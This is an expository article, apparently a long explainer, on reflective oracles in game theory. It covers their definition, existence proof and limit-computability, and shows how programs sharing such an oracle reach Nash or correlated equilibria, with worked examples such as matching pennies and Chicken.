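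Their players are probabilistic oracle machines. These are programs that can toss coins with any rational probability of heads and can put questions to an oracle. A query (*M*, *p*) consists of such a machine *M* and a rational number *p* between 0 and 1. It asks, roughly, whether *M* outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*. For now, suppose that *M* is certain to stop eventually and output either 0 or 1. The oracle is reflective if it satisfies two conditions for every query:

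- If *M* outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*, the oracle answers 1.
- If *M* outputs 1 with probability less than *p*, the oracle answers 0.

If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may give either answer or choose between them at random, with any probabilities. The conditions apply even when *M* consults the same oracle and *M*'s behaviour depends on the answers.

In an easy case, a machine tosses one coin and outputs 1 with probability 1/3. The oracle must answer 1 when *p* is 1/4 and 0 when *p* is 1/2, and it can give either answer only when *p* is 1/3. Another program could find the machine's probability by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. The answer for 1/2 shows that the probability is at most 1/2, the answer for 1/4 that it is at least 1/4, the answer for 3/8 that it is at most 3/8, and so on. If a search like this tests the exact probability, the answer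 may be random, but either answer leaves the correct value at one end of the remaining range, so the search still converges to it. However, no finite number of answers can prove that a probability is exactly *p* rather than very slightly different.

Separate calls to the oracle are independent, even when they contain the same query, so the oracle is completely described by the probability *O*(*M*, *p*) that it answers 1 to each query (*M*, *p*). Suppose Row chooses a side in a game by making one query. If the oracle always repeated its first answer to a query, Column could make the same query, find out which side Row will show, and win every time. With independent calls, Column can find out how likely Row is to show heads, but not the result of Row's own call.

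### The liar and the truth-teller

The program from the diagonal argument no longer causes a contradiction. Let *L* be a machine that queries the oracle on (*L*, 1/2) and outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability *x*, then *L* outputs 1 with probability 1 − *x*.

If *x* were less than 1/2, *L* would output 1 with probability greater than 1/2. The first condition would then require the oracle always to answer 1, so *x* would be 1, a contradiction. If *x* were greater than 1/2, the second condition would require *x* to be 0, another contradiction. So *x* must be 1/2. Then *L* outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the conditions allow the oracle to answer at random. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that every reflective oracle must therefore answer this query as if by a fair coin toss. *Embedded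 Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses the same machine to show that any deterministic answer would lead to a paradox.

The liar's probability of outputting 1 must equal the threshold in its query, so the probability isn't always 1/2. If the threshold is 1/3, for example, the same argument shows that the oracle must answer 1 with probability 2/3, so that the liar outputs 1 with probability 1/3.

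Predicting its own output more precisely doesn't let the liar contradict the oracle. Suppose a machine uses the halving method to estimate its own probability of outputting 1. It stops when the remaining range is 1/8 wide, takes the midpoint as its estimate, and outputs 1 if the estimate is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. The first query compares the probability with 1/2, and its answer determines which side of 1/2 the estimate falls on, so the machine behaves exactly like *L*. It outputs 1 with probability 1/2, and its estimate is 7/16 or 9/16, each half the time. Both estimates are within 1/16 of the true probability.

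Let *T* be a machine that queries the oracle with the same question about itself but outputs the oracle's answer unchanged. If the oracle answers 1 with probability *x*, so does *T*. If *x* is greater than 1/2, the first condition requires *x* to be 1, and if *x* is less than 1/2, the second requires *x* to be 0. If *x* is exactly 1/2, neither condition applies. So the possible values of *x* are 0, 1/2 and 1.

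Every reflective oracle gives the same answer about the liar, but reflective oracles can differ about the truth-teller, so the definition doesn't single out one oracle. Averaging two reflective oracles also doesn't always give another. Averaging an oracle that always answers 0 about *T* with one that always answers 1 works for this query, but averaging the first with one that answers 1 half the time gives a probability of 1/4, which the second condition rules out. The liar resembles matching pennies, which has one equilibrium, and the truth-teller resembles a coordination game, which has three. These resemblances reflect a general link between reflective oracles and Nash equilibria.

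### Why reflective oracles exist

Suitable answers are easy to find for one machine, but an oracle has to answer queries about infinitely many machines that can all refer to one another. Fallenstein and colleagues show that such an oracle exists, using the same kind of argument that Nash used to prove that equilibria exist.

For the liar, suppose the oracle currently answers 1 with probability *x*. Given the liar's resulting behaviour, the two conditions allow only a probability of 1 if *x* is below 1/2, only 0 if *x* is above 1/2, and anything from 0 to 1 if *x* is exactly 1/2. The graph of these allowed probabilities against *x* is a horizontal line at height 1, a vertical line down at *x* = 1/2, and a horizontal line at height 0. It crosses the diagonal, where the new probability equals the old one, only at 1/2. For the truth-teller, the graph steps up instead of down and meets the diagonal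 at 0, 1/2 and 1. If the oracle had to answer 0 in the case of equality, the vertical line would disappear and the liar's graph would never meet the diagonal.

The full proof does this for all machines at once. It starts with two infinite lists of numbers between 0 and 1. One list contains a number query(*M*, *p*) for every query, which represents the probability that the oracle answers 1. The other contains a number eval(*M*) for every machine, which represents the probability that *M* outputs 1. At first these can be any numbers, and they needn't match what the machines would really do.

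A set-valued map assigns to each pair of lists all the new pairs that are consistent with it. The new query(*M*, *p*) must be 1 if the old eval(*M*) is greater than *p*, and 0 if it is less. If they are equal, the new query(*M*, *p*) can be any number from 0 to 1. The new eval(*M*) depends on *M*'s first step. A machine here means a program together with the current contents of its memory, so each step of a computation turns one machine into another.

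| First step of *M* | New value of eval(*M*) |
|---|---|
| Computes something and becomes *N* | eval(*N*) |
| Tosses a coin and becomes *N* with probability *r*, otherwise *N*′ | *r* × eval(*N*) + (1 − *r*) × eval(*N*′) |
| Asks (*K*, *p*) and becomes *N* if the answer is 1, otherwise *N*′ | query(*K*, *p*) × eval(*N*) + (1 − query(*K*, *p*)) × eval(*N*′) |
| Stops with output 1 | 1 |
| Stops with output 0 | 0 |
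| Stops with any other output | Any number from 0 to 1 |

The liar *L*, for example, queries the oracle on (*L*, 1/2). If the answer is 1, it becomes a machine that stops with output 0; otherwise, it becomes one that stops with output 1. Once the eval values for these two machines are correct, the third line of the table gives eval(*L*) = 1 − query(*L*, 1/2), as in the earlier calculation.

A fixed point is a pair of lists that is among the new pairs the map assigns to it. At a fixed point, the numbers describe a real oracle and what machines do when they use it. To prove this, we show that for any number of steps *t*, eval(*M*) is at least the probability that *M* outputs 1 within *t* steps, and at most the probability that *M* doesn't output 0 within *t* steps. For *t* = 0, this just means that eval(*M*) lies between 0 and 1. We then use each line of the table to show that if the bounds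 hold for *t* steps, they also hold for *t* + 1. If *M* is certain to stop with output 0 or 1, the two bounds converge to the same number as *t* grows, so eval(*M*) is the probability that *M* outputs 1. The rule for query(*M*, *p*) then becomes the definition of a reflective oracle.

It remains to show that a fixed point exists. Nash could use Kakutani's theorem in its original form because finitely many probabilities describe the strategies in a finite game. Here there are infinitely many, so the proof needs a generalisation that Ky Fan published in 1952. It requires three things:

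- **The space of lists is convex and compact.** A blend of two lists of numbers between 0 and 1 is another such list, so the space is convex. Compactness follows from Tychonoff's theorem. In this case it means that any sequence of lists has a subsequence in which every entry converges.
- **The set of new lists is never empty, and is convex and closed.** The rules either fix an entry at one number or allow the whole range from 0 to 1, and they treat each entry separately.
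- **The map has a closed graph.** If a sequence of old lists converges, and a sequence of new lists consistent with them also converges, the limits must be consistent with each other.

The closed graph depends on the oracle being free to give any answer when eval(*M*) equals *p*. If the old values of eval(*M*) converge to a number greater than *p*, they are eventually all greater than *p*, so the new values of query(*M*, *p*) are eventually all 1 and converge to 1. The same argument works for a limit below *p*. If the limit is exactly *p*, any limit of the new values is allowed. If the oracle had to answer 0 in that case, the graph would not be closed, because values slightly above *p* could converge to *p* while the answers stayed at 1. The rules for eval(*M*) also satisfy the condition because they use only addition and multiplication, which preserve limits.

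Wyeth and colleagues point out that Fan's theorem uses a kind of continuity that we can check with convergent sequences only if the space has a suitable measure of distance. This space has one, because we can number all the machines and all the rational thresholds 1, 2, 3 and so on.

The proof also shows that we can choose any set of queries, fix the oracle's answers to all other queries however we like, and still find an oracle that satisfies the two conditions on the chosen set. Its answers on that set will be right even about machines that rely on the fixed answers, which may be wrong.

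### Programs that may never stop

So far the conditions apply only to machines that are certain to stop. But it is often impossible to tell whether a machine will stop. An oracle that could always tell would bring back the contradiction, because a machine could ask whether it will itself run forever and then do the opposite of what the oracle answers.

An early version of the oracle gave useful answers only about machines that stop with probability 1 however the oracle behaves. Fallenstein (2015), in *Multibit reflective oracles*, removed this restriction, following a discussion with Christiano. If a machine runs forever without producing an output, the oracle treats it as if it had produced one. The conditions then become:

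- If *M* outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*, the oracle answers 1.
- If *M* outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − *p*, the oracle answers 0.

Suppose a machine *M* outputs 1 with probability 1/2, outputs 0 with probability 1/4, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer 1 for thresholds below 1/2 and 0 for thresholds above 3/4, but neither condition applies in between. The existence proof covers this case because it shows that eval(*M*) lies between the probability that *M* outputs 1 and the probability that *M* doesn't output 0, which here are 1/2 and 3/4. The oracle answers 1 for thresholds below eval(*M*) and 0 for thresholds above it, as though *M* always stopped and output 1 with probability eval(*M*).

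Leike and colleagues use a looser definition that doesn't require a single cutoff. Their oracle could answer 0 at a threshold of 0.55 and 1 at 0.65. If some of these answers are random, the halving method can give different numbers on different runs, so they take the average. Wyeth and colleagues return to a single cutoff, which they extend to machines with more than two possible outputs. Each output has its own cutoff, and the cutoffs must add up to 1 so that they form a probability distribution.

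This way of filling in missing outputs also avoids the hierarchy of ever stronger oracles. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) explains how this works for an ideal predictor of the kind Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, which averages the forecasts of all programs and gives more weight to shorter ones. If the programs use a deterministic oracle, calculating the predictor's forecasts takes a stronger oracle. If the programs also use that stronger oracle, the predictor needs one that is stronger still. With a reflective oracle, every program yields a complete set of probabilities. One of the programs then gives every sequence of outcomes at least as much probability as the weighted average does, so the predictor can belong to the same class as the programs it predicts.

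### Can a computer find a reflective oracle?

No ordinary program can calculate a reflective oracle's probabilities to arbitrary accuracy. If one could, we could write a machine *D* that calculates *O*(*D*, 1/2) to within 1/3, then outputs 0 if the result is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. *D* always stops and never tosses a coin or consults the oracle, so its output is certain. The oracle must therefore predict that output with certainty, and an accuracy of 1/3 is enough for *D* to determine the prediction. But *D* then outputs the opposite, which is a contradiction. The liar *L* causes no contradiction because it receives only one random answer from the oracle and can't calculate the probability behind it.

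Leike and colleagues proved that at least one reflective oracle is nevertheless limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that converge to the oracle's probabilities, although we never know how close the latest guess is. Their program searches partial tables of answers. At stage *k*, a table covers the first *k* queries in a fixed list and gives each a probability that is a multiple of 1/2ᵏ.

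To test a table, the program runs the machines in those queries for *k* steps, using the table in place of the oracle. It abandons a run if the machine makes a query that isn't in the table, and it slightly reduces the probability of each answer to allow for rounding. These measures can only lower a machine's chances of outputting 0 or 1. So if a machine still outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*, it would also do so with any full oracle that the table approximates, and the program rejects the table unless its answer to that query is 1.

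When a table passes, the program looks for a more precise one that covers one more query and stays close to the first. If none passes, it goes back and tries a different table at an earlier stage. Each stage has only finitely many tables, so the program can change its table at any stage only finitely often. The tables therefore converge to an oracle. This oracle is reflective, because if a machine's probability of outputting 1 is greater than *p*, a long enough run will show this, and every later table must answer 1. However, we can't tell when the program has made its last change to a given stage.

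Leike and colleagues contrast their constructive proof with the original, which relies on the axiom of choice, but they still use the original theorem to guarantee that the search never runs out of tables.

The result also shows that no single program can solve the halting problem with every reflective oracle, so reflective oracles are not simply halting oracles. If such a program existed, it would work with the limit-computable oracle. We could then calculate any limit-computable number to a chosen accuracy, by asking whether the guesses for that number will ever again move by more than a given amount. That would let us build the contradictory machine *D*.

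Some reflective oracles, however, do contain the solution to the halting problem. For each number *n*, consider a machine that stores *n* and then runs forever without consulting the oracle. The existence theorem lets us choose in advance the probability with which the oracle treats each of these machines as outputting 1. We could choose 1 if the *n*th ordinary program stops and 0 if it doesn't. Anyone who knew that the oracle had this property could use it to find out whether any given ordinary program stops. A program without information about which reflective oracle it had could not rely on the answers.

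In the same way, we can store any infinite sequence of zeros and ones in a reflective oracle. There are more such sequences than programs, so some are not limit-computable, and neither are the oracles that contain them. Wyeth and colleagues conclude that any probability distribution over sequences is computable with some reflective oracle, although no single oracle works for all of them. Distributions that are computable without an oracle are computable with every reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues leave open whether this is true of any others.

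## Why do players who share a reflective oracle reach Nash equilibrium?

A reflective oracle answers questions about what programs will do, but a player in a game has to choose an action. Fallenstein and colleagues turn answers into actions with a very short program, which asks the oracle one question and takes whichever action the answer indicates. If every player is such a program and they all consult the same reflective oracle, their probabilities of taking each action form a Nash equilibrium.

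### A player that makes one query

A single player has two actions, 0 and 1. A world program simulates the player's surroundings and returns a description of what happens. If the player is unsure about its surroundings, the world program first picks one possibility at random, with probabilities that match the player's beliefs. The player is also a program, which the world program runs when the player has to act. In one example, the world program pays the player $20 for action 0 and $15 for action 1.

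The player follows causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it would cause. Its main rival, evidential decision theory, evaluates an action by how good it would be to learn that one had taken it. To find out what an action would cause, we replace the player's program in the world program with that action and leave everything else unchanged. Let *u*(0) and *u*(1) be the utilities of the outcomes that result from actions 0 and 1. We can take them to be rational numbers from 0 to 1, because rescaling a player's payoffs doesn't change their preferences.

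The player could estimate the average utility of each action by running these altered world programs many times. But if the world contains another player who does the same, the simulations never end. Fallenstein and colleagues instead define a comparison machine *E*, which runs the world program once with each action and then outputs 1 with probability

(*u*(1) − *u*(0) + 1)/2

and 0 otherwise. The player queries the oracle on (*E*, 1/2) and takes the action that the oracle returns. In the example, if $20 has utility 1 and $15 has utility 3/4, *E* outputs 1 with probability 3/8. This is below 1/2, so a reflective oracle must answer 0, and the player collects $20.

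When the world contains coin tosses or other players, *u*(0) and *u*(1) can vary from run to run. Let *U*(0) and *U*(1) be their averages. *E*'s overall probability of outputting 1 is the average of the formula above, which is 1/2 + (*U*(1) − *U*(0))/2. This is above 1/2 when action 1 is better on average, below 1/2 when action 0 is better, and exactly 1/2 when they are equally good. *E* tries each action only once, but the oracle's answer depends on all the ways a run could turn out, so the player doesn't have to average anything. The player only asks the oracle about *E* and doesn't have to run it.

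An oracle is reflective on a set of queries if it satisfies the two conditions for those queries. Theorem 3.1 of Fallenstein and colleagues states that the oracle is reflective on the query (*E*, 1/2) if and only if the player always takes an action with the highest expected utility. If *U*(1) is greater than *U*(0), reflectivity requires the answer 1 and maximising expected utility requires action 1. These requirements are the same because the player's action is the oracle's answer. The same reasoning applies if *U*(0) is greater. If the two are equal, reflectivity allows any answer and either action maximises expected utility.

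The oracle gives a player an answer even when *U*(0) and *U*(1) are equal. Wyeth and colleagues point out that being able to estimate the two values as accurately as necessary is not enough in that case, because a program that refines its estimates until one is clearly larger will never stop. In a mixed equilibrium, the values are equal for every player who mixes.

### Several players at once

The world program now contains *n* players of this kind, and *F*(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ) is the outcome when they take the actions *a*₁ to *a*ₙ. Each player *i* has a utility function and a comparison machine *E*ᵢ. The machine evaluates an action for player *i* by inserting it into *F* and running the other players' programs to get their actions.

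Each player's program asks the oracle about its comparison machine but never runs that machine, so the endless simulation does not return. For example, Row's comparison machine runs Column's program, which only asks about Column's comparison machine, even though that machine would run Row's program. Every player's program stops after one call to the oracle, so other programs can safely run it. Kleene's recursion theorem ensures that the programs can refer to one another's code.

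Let *s*ᵢ be the probability that player *i* takes action 1. Theorem 4.1 states that (*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ) is a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on all *n* queries (*E*ᵢ, 1/2).

The proof applies Theorem 3.1 to each player in turn. Separate calls to the oracle are independent, so the other players' actions are independent too, as they are when people play mixed strategies. Player *i*'s expected utility from an action is therefore the expected payoff of that action against the others' mixed strategies. By Theorem 3.1, the oracle is reflective on player *i*'s query exactly when *i* takes only actions that maximise this payoff, which means that *s*ᵢ is a best response. The strategies therefore form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle is reflective on every player's query.

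Every reflective oracle therefore produces an equilibrium in every such game. Conversely, every equilibrium of a two-action game with rational payoffs comes from some reflective oracle. To construct one, we let *F* return the players' actions and choose the oracle's answers to the *n* queries to match the equilibrium probabilities. The comparison machines depend on no other answers, so by Theorem 4.1 the oracle is reflective on these queries. The existence theorem for reflective oracles then lets us fill in the remaining answers.

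### Uneven matching pennies with an oracle

Let heads be action 1 in uneven matching pennies. Suppose the oracle answers 1 to Row's query with probability *x* and to Column's with probability *y*, so these are also their probabilities of showing heads. The payoffs already lie between 0 and 1. Row expects *y* from heads and (1 − *y*)/2 from tails, so Row's comparison machine outputs 1 with probability

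(*y* − (1 − *y*)/2 + 1)/2 = (1 + 3*y*)/4.

Column expects 1 − *x* from heads and *x* from tails, so Column's comparison machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − *x*.

If *x* is 1/2 and *y* is 1/3, both machines output 1 with probability exactly 1/2. The oracle may then answer both queries at random with any probabilities, including 1/2 and 1/3, so these answers are consistent.

The next table shows how Row's comparison machine works in this case. The machine runs Column's program twice, once to evaluate heads and once to evaluate tails, and the two runs can give different results.

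| Column's side when Row tries heads | Column's side when Row tries tails | Probability | Row's utility from heads | Row's utility from tails | Chance that the machine outputs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | 1/9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Heads | Tails | 2/9 | 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Tails | Heads | 2/9 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Tails | Tails | 4/9 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Weighting the last column by the probabilities gives 1/9 + 1/6 + 1/9 + 1/9 = 1/2.

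Now suppose the oracle answered Column's query with 1 half the time. Row's machine would output 1 with probability 0.625, so the oracle would always have to answer 1 to Row's query, and Row would always show heads. Column's machine would then never output 1, so the oracle would always have to answer 0 to Column's query, which contradicts our assumption. The game has only one equilibrium, so by Theorem 4.1 every reflective oracle must answer 1 with probability 1/2 to Row's query and 1/3 to Column's.

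This also explains why Column mixes in the right proportions despite having no reason to prefer them. Column's own query is a tie, so on its own it would allow any answer. The answer has to be 1 with probability 1/3 because any other probability would break the tie in Row's query. Column's program doesn't calculate this probability or adjust its play to keep Row indifferent. Neither player's program contains a coin toss, so all the randomness in their play comes from the oracle.

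In the coordination game, different reflective oracles can lead to different equilibria. Let action 1 be the action with the higher payoff, and halve the payoffs so that they lie between 0 and 1. Row's comparison machine again outputs 1 with probability (1 + 3*y*)/4, and Column's now outputs 1 with probability (1 + 3*x*)/4. *x* and *y* can both be 0, both be 1, or both be 1/3, and these are the game's three equilibria.

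To be sure of reaching equilibrium, the players have to share an oracle. Suppose Row consults one that leads both players to the higher-payoff action, and Column consults another that leads them to the lower-payoff one. Each oracle is right about the programs that consult it, but Row chooses C and Column chooses d, so both get nothing, like the two mistaken players in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example.

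### More actions and more rounds

A player with more than two actions can compare them in sequence. Its program compares the first two actions, then the winner with the third, and so on through the rest. Wyeth and colleagues build a separate comparison machine for each pair of actions. If the oracle is reflective, an action can win a comparison only if it is at least as good as the other, so the final winner is a best response.

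For example, rock–paper–scissors has one equilibrium, in which each player chooses each action with probability 1/3. All comparisons between actions are then ties. The oracle can pick rock or paper with equal probability, and then pick scissors over that action with probability 1/3. Rock and paper are each chosen with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, as the equilibrium requires.

With more than two actions, the "only if" half of Theorem 4.1 needs a small change, because equilibrium play doesn't prove that the oracle is reflective on every comparison. An oracle could wrongly rank two bad actions and still lead the player to a third action that is better than both. A reflective oracle still always produces an equilibrium, and its freedom in how it answers ties is enough to produce any equilibrium of a game with rational payoffs.

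Wyeth and colleagues extend the result to games with many rounds, even infinitely many, in which players give less weight to later payoffs. A player then has to compare the total value of each action, assuming the player acts optimally afterwards. A program can use the oracle to predict the opponents and calculate these values over a limited number of rounds. Because distant payoffs count for little, the program can limit the error from ignoring later rounds to any desired size by including enough rounds. The comparison machine uses these values in place of *u*(0) and *u*(1).

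In any game whose rules a program can simulate, programs with a reflective oracle can provably all play best responses to one another. Each program queries the oracle again after every sequence of moves, and would choose optimally even after sequences that never occur. Their strategies therefore form a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning they would still be in equilibrium if play started from any later point.

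### What causal decision theory contributes

The comparison machine changes one player's action and leaves every other player's program unchanged. This matters when the players are similar. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. In Aumann's version, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets nothing.

If cooperation is action 1 and the payoffs are divided by 6, a player's comparison machine outputs 1 with probability 5/12 − *y*/4, where *y* is the probability that the opponent cooperates. This is at most 5/12, so a reflective oracle must answer 0 and the player defects. This holds even if the opponent runs the same program, because the two players' actions come from separate calls to the oracle, and the comparison machine replaces only the player's own action.

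The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* discusses the same situation for two people who know that they think alike. If one cooperates, that is good evidence that the other will too, but it doesn't cause the other to cooperate. Causal decision theory therefore recommends defecting, while evidential decision theory recommends cooperating. Critics of causal decision theory object that people who follow the evidential advice end up better off. Defenders of causal decision theory reply that these are unusual situations that reward irrational choices.

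Taylor and five others considered the evidential alternative at a one-day workshop in May 2015. Their *MIRIx Stanford report* proposes an "evidential equilibrium", in which each action is best given what it indicates about the other players. Suppose both players cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε. A player who cooperates can expect 2 and a player who defects can expect 1, so cooperating is better, even as ε shrinks to zero. But a reader pointed out that this definition rules out very little, because we can choose what an action that players almost never take would indicate, and can often make it indicate something bad. The person who proposed the definition replied that it was probably wrong.

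*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* presents a more developed theory of this kind. Its agents use reflective oracles to predict their own actions along with everything else, and treat their own choices as evidence about similar agents, so an agent can justify cooperating with a copy of itself. The theory replaces Nash equilibrium with an "embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's behaviour is best given how similar the agents are. So players who share a reflective oracle reach Nash equilibrium if they compare their actions causally, but the oracle alone doesn't guarantee it.

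Evidence can matter even to causal players, though in a different way. Fallenstein and colleagues compare their result to James Joyce and Allan Gibbard's idea of self-ratification. An action ratifies itself if it still has the best consequences after accounting for what choosing it reveals. In matching pennies between players who predict each other accurately, if Row chose heads, that would reveal that Column had predicted heads and would show tails, so Row would prefer tails. A definite choice of tails fails in the same way, but a decision to mix in the equilibrium proportions ratifies itself. Reflectivity imposes a similar requirement on all the players together, because the oracle's answers have to remain correct once everyone acts on them.

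### Turning queries into a game

Theorem 4.1 uses a reflective oracle to find a Nash equilibrium, while Theorem 5.1 uses a Nash equilibrium to find suitable oracle answers for a finite set of *n* queries. The set must be closed, meaning that the machines in these queries consult the oracle only on queries in the set, and bounded, meaning that no machine makes more than *B* calls. A machine that repeats a query until it gets the answer 1 would violate the bound.

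The game in the theorem has *n*(2*B* + 1) players, each with two actions. Each query has one main player, *B* copy players and *B* auxiliary players. In any Nash equilibrium, the main players' probabilities of choosing 1 are reflective answers to the queries.

A main player for the query (*M*, *p*) receives a payoff of *p* for choosing 0. Its expected payoff for choosing 1 is the probability that *M* outputs 1 when the copy players' actions stand in for the oracle's answers. The main player chooses 1 if this probability is above *p* and 0 if it is below *p*. These are the two conditions for a reflective oracle, provided that each copy player chooses 1 with the same probability as the main player it copies.

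The copies are necessary because a machine can make the same query more than once. Suppose a machine makes one query twice and outputs 1 only if both answers are 1. If the oracle answers 1 with probability *x*, the machine outputs 1 with probability *x*². Expected payoffs are linear in each player's probability, so producing *x*² takes two independent players who each choose 1 with probability *x*. A copy is also needed when a machine queries the oracle about itself. A main player evaluating action 1 treats their own action as fixed, so the copy has to represent how likely they were to choose 1.

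To keep the copies accurate, each copy player plays a variant of matching pennies with an auxiliary player. The copy gets 1 for matching the auxiliary player's action. The auxiliary player tries to catch the copy differing from the main player:

- Choosing 0 pays the auxiliary player 1 if the main player chose 0 and the copy chose 1.
- Choosing 1 pays the auxiliary player 1 if the main player chose 1 and the copy chose 0.

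Suppose the main player chooses 1 with probability *q* and the copy chooses 1 with probability *c*. The auxiliary player expects (1 − *q*)*c* from choosing 0 and *q*(1 − *c*) from choosing 1, a difference of *c* − *q*. If *c* were greater than *q*, the auxiliary player would always choose 0. The copy would then want to choose 0 as well, so *c* would be 0, which can't be greater than *q*. If *c* were less than *q*, both would choose 1, so *c* would be 1, which can't be less than *q*. In equilibrium, *c* must therefore equal *q*.

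The liar machine asks whether it will output 1 with probability above 1/2, and outputs the opposite of the answer. This is one query with one call, so the game has three players. The main player gets 1/2 for choosing 0. For choosing 1, it gets 1 if the copy chooses 0 and nothing otherwise. Since the copy chooses 1 with probability *q*, the main player's expected payoff from choosing 1 is 1 − *q*. If *q* were below 1/2, the main player would always choose 1, and if it were above 1/2, the main player would always choose 0. Both cases are contradictions, so *q* is 1/2, which is the answer that every reflective oracle must give. The auxiliary player must also choose 1 half the time to keep the copy indifferent.

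For the truth-teller, which outputs the answer unchanged, we only have to reverse the main player's reward for action 1. The main player's expected reward for that action is then *q*, and the game has equilibria at *q* = 0, 1/2 and 1.

This construction can produce a game with many more players than the original. In two-player uneven matching pennies, each comparison machine runs the opponent's program twice, so there are two queries with up to two calls each. Theorem 5.1 turns them into a game with ten players. The construction also can't produce a complete reflective oracle, which has to answer infinitely many queries. But the proof needs only Nash's theorem for finite games, and any method for finding Nash equilibria also finds reflective answers to a suitable set of queries.

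### Oracles whose answers are correlated

All of these results rely on independent calls to the oracle. In Chicken, this independence prevents the drivers from reaching the mediator's correlated equilibrium, in which they never crash.

The workshop behind the *MIRIx Stanford report* tried to remove this restriction. The oracle would draw a complete list of definite answers at random for all the players to use, instead of answering each call separately. But the participants kept the original test for reflectivity, and the result was what they called "joint Nash equilibrium", not correlated equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each action that a player sometimes takes must be best against the overall distribution of the other players' actions, ignoring what the player's own answer reveals about theirs.

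Chicken shows what can go wrong when players' moves are correlated. Suppose the drivers swerve together with probability 2/3 and go straight together with probability 1/3. Each driver swerves two-thirds of the time overall, and against that frequency swerving and going straight both seem to have an expected payoff of 14/3. This makes the arrangement a joint Nash equilibrium, even though a driver who goes straight always crashes. A public coin toss to decide who swerves isn't a joint Nash equilibrium, because each driver goes straight half the time, and against that frequency swerving has an expected payoff of 4 and going straight only 3.5.

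With three players, a joint Nash equilibrium can also include correlation between two opponents. In Dekel and Siniscalchi's version of Matt's game, for example, the coins tend to match, but neither Rowena nor Colin treats their own coin's side as evidence about the other's.

Taylor later solved the problem by taking the player's own answer into account. The construction starts with a finite list of machines that are all certain to stop. An oracle *O* assigns one definite answer *O*(*M*) to each machine *M*, and an oracle distribution *D* gives a probability to each oracle. Each machine outputs a question of the form "Which of these options has the highest expected value under *D*?" The distribution is reflective if, for every machine *M* and every answer *a* that *M* receives with positive probability, *a* is still a correct answer under *D* conditional on *O*(*M*) = *a*.

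A machine's question may not depend on the probabilities of its own answers, because the liar would then become a paradox again. Conditional on the answer being 1, the oracle is certain to answer 1, so the correct answer to the liar's question would be 0, and vice versa. An ordinary reflective oracle avoids this because the liar's probability of outputting 1 is exactly at the threshold, but conditioning on the answer removes the uncertainty that made this tie possible. Reflective oracle distributions therefore can't handle the self-prediction that motivated reflective oracles.

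In a game, each player *i* has a machine *M*ᵢ whose options are *i*'s actions, and *i* takes the action *O*(*M*ᵢ). The value of an action is *i*'s payoff from it when every other player *j* takes *O*(*M*ⱼ). Conditioning on the oracle's answer for Row being "swerve" gives the same beliefs about Column as hearing a mediator say "swerve". Reflectivity therefore requires that no player has a reason to depart from the action they receive, which is the definition of correlated equilibrium. Taylor showed that the reflective distributions for these machines correspond exactly to the game's correlated equilibria.

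For Chicken, let *D* give probability 1/3 to each of three oracles, one for each outcome without a crash. If Row's answer is "swerve", two oracles are possible and equally likely. If it is "straight", only one is possible, and in it Column swerves. Row would have the same beliefs after hearing the mediator, so both answers are correct. The same holds for Column, so *D* is reflective. The distribution in which both drivers sometimes go straight together is not reflective, because a driver who receives "straight" gets 0 from obeying and 2 from swerving.

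If the players' answers are independent, conditioning on one doesn't change the probabilities of the others, so the result is again a Nash equilibrium. Taylor used this special case and Kakutani's theorem to prove that reflective oracle distributions always exist.

### Why correlation makes the set convex

Aumann showed that the correlated equilibria of a finite game are the solutions to a list of linear inequalities. In Chicken, let *a* be the probability that both swerve, *b* that only Column goes straight, *c* that only Row goes straight, and *d* that they crash. Row has no reason to disobey "swerve" if 6*a* + 2*b* is at least 7*a*, or 2*b* is at least *a*. Row has no reason to disobey "straight" if 7*c* is at least 6*c* + 2*d*, or *c* is at least 2*d*. The matching conditions for Column are that 2*c* is at least *a* and *b* is at least 2*d*.

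Any weighted average of two distributions that satisfy these inequalities also satisfies them, so the set of such distributions is convex. The inequalities also make it easy to look for better equilibria. For example, the mediator can have both drivers swerve half the time, only the first go straight a quarter of the time, and only the second go straight the remaining quarter. This raises each driver's expected payoff from 5 to 5.25.

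The set of reflective oracle distributions is convex for the same reason. If an answer is correct, conditional on a machine receiving it, under each of two distributions, then it is also correct under any mixture of them.

Ordinary reflective oracles don't have this property, as the truth-teller showed, and Chicken makes the reason clearer. One reflective oracle makes Row go straight and Column swerve, and another does the reverse. If we average their answers, we lose the information about which answers belong together. Each driver then goes straight half the time, independently of the other, and they crash a quarter of the time. Swerving is better against an opponent who goes straight half the time, so a reflective oracle would have to make both drivers swerve, and the average is therefore not reflective. If we instead toss a coin to choose one of the two oracles for both drivers, their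 answers stay matched and exactly one driver always goes straight, which is a correlated equilibrium.

Taylor wanted convexity to study how the outcome changes when the payoffs or the players' own policies change. In the coordination game, suppose both players receive a subsidy *s* for choosing the worse-paid action, whatever the other does. If *s* is below −1, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to choose the unsubsidised action. If *s* is above 2, the only one is for both to choose the subsidised action. Any rule that picks one Nash equilibrium must therefore jump as *s* rises. A correlated equilibrium can instead change gradually, with a public lottery choosing between the two ways of matching and the chance of the subsidised one rising from 0 to 1 as *s* goes from −1 to 2. Both ways of matching are Nash equilibria throughout this range, and Aumann noted that any lottery over Nash equilibria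 is a correlated equilibrium.

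## Can players learn the right beliefs about each other?

Theorems A and B assume that players' beliefs already fit together, but don't explain how they come to do so. Dekel and Siniscalchi thought that theories of learning might explain this better than strategic reasoning can. For example, if Row and Column play the same game every day, each can revise their expectations after seeing what the other does.

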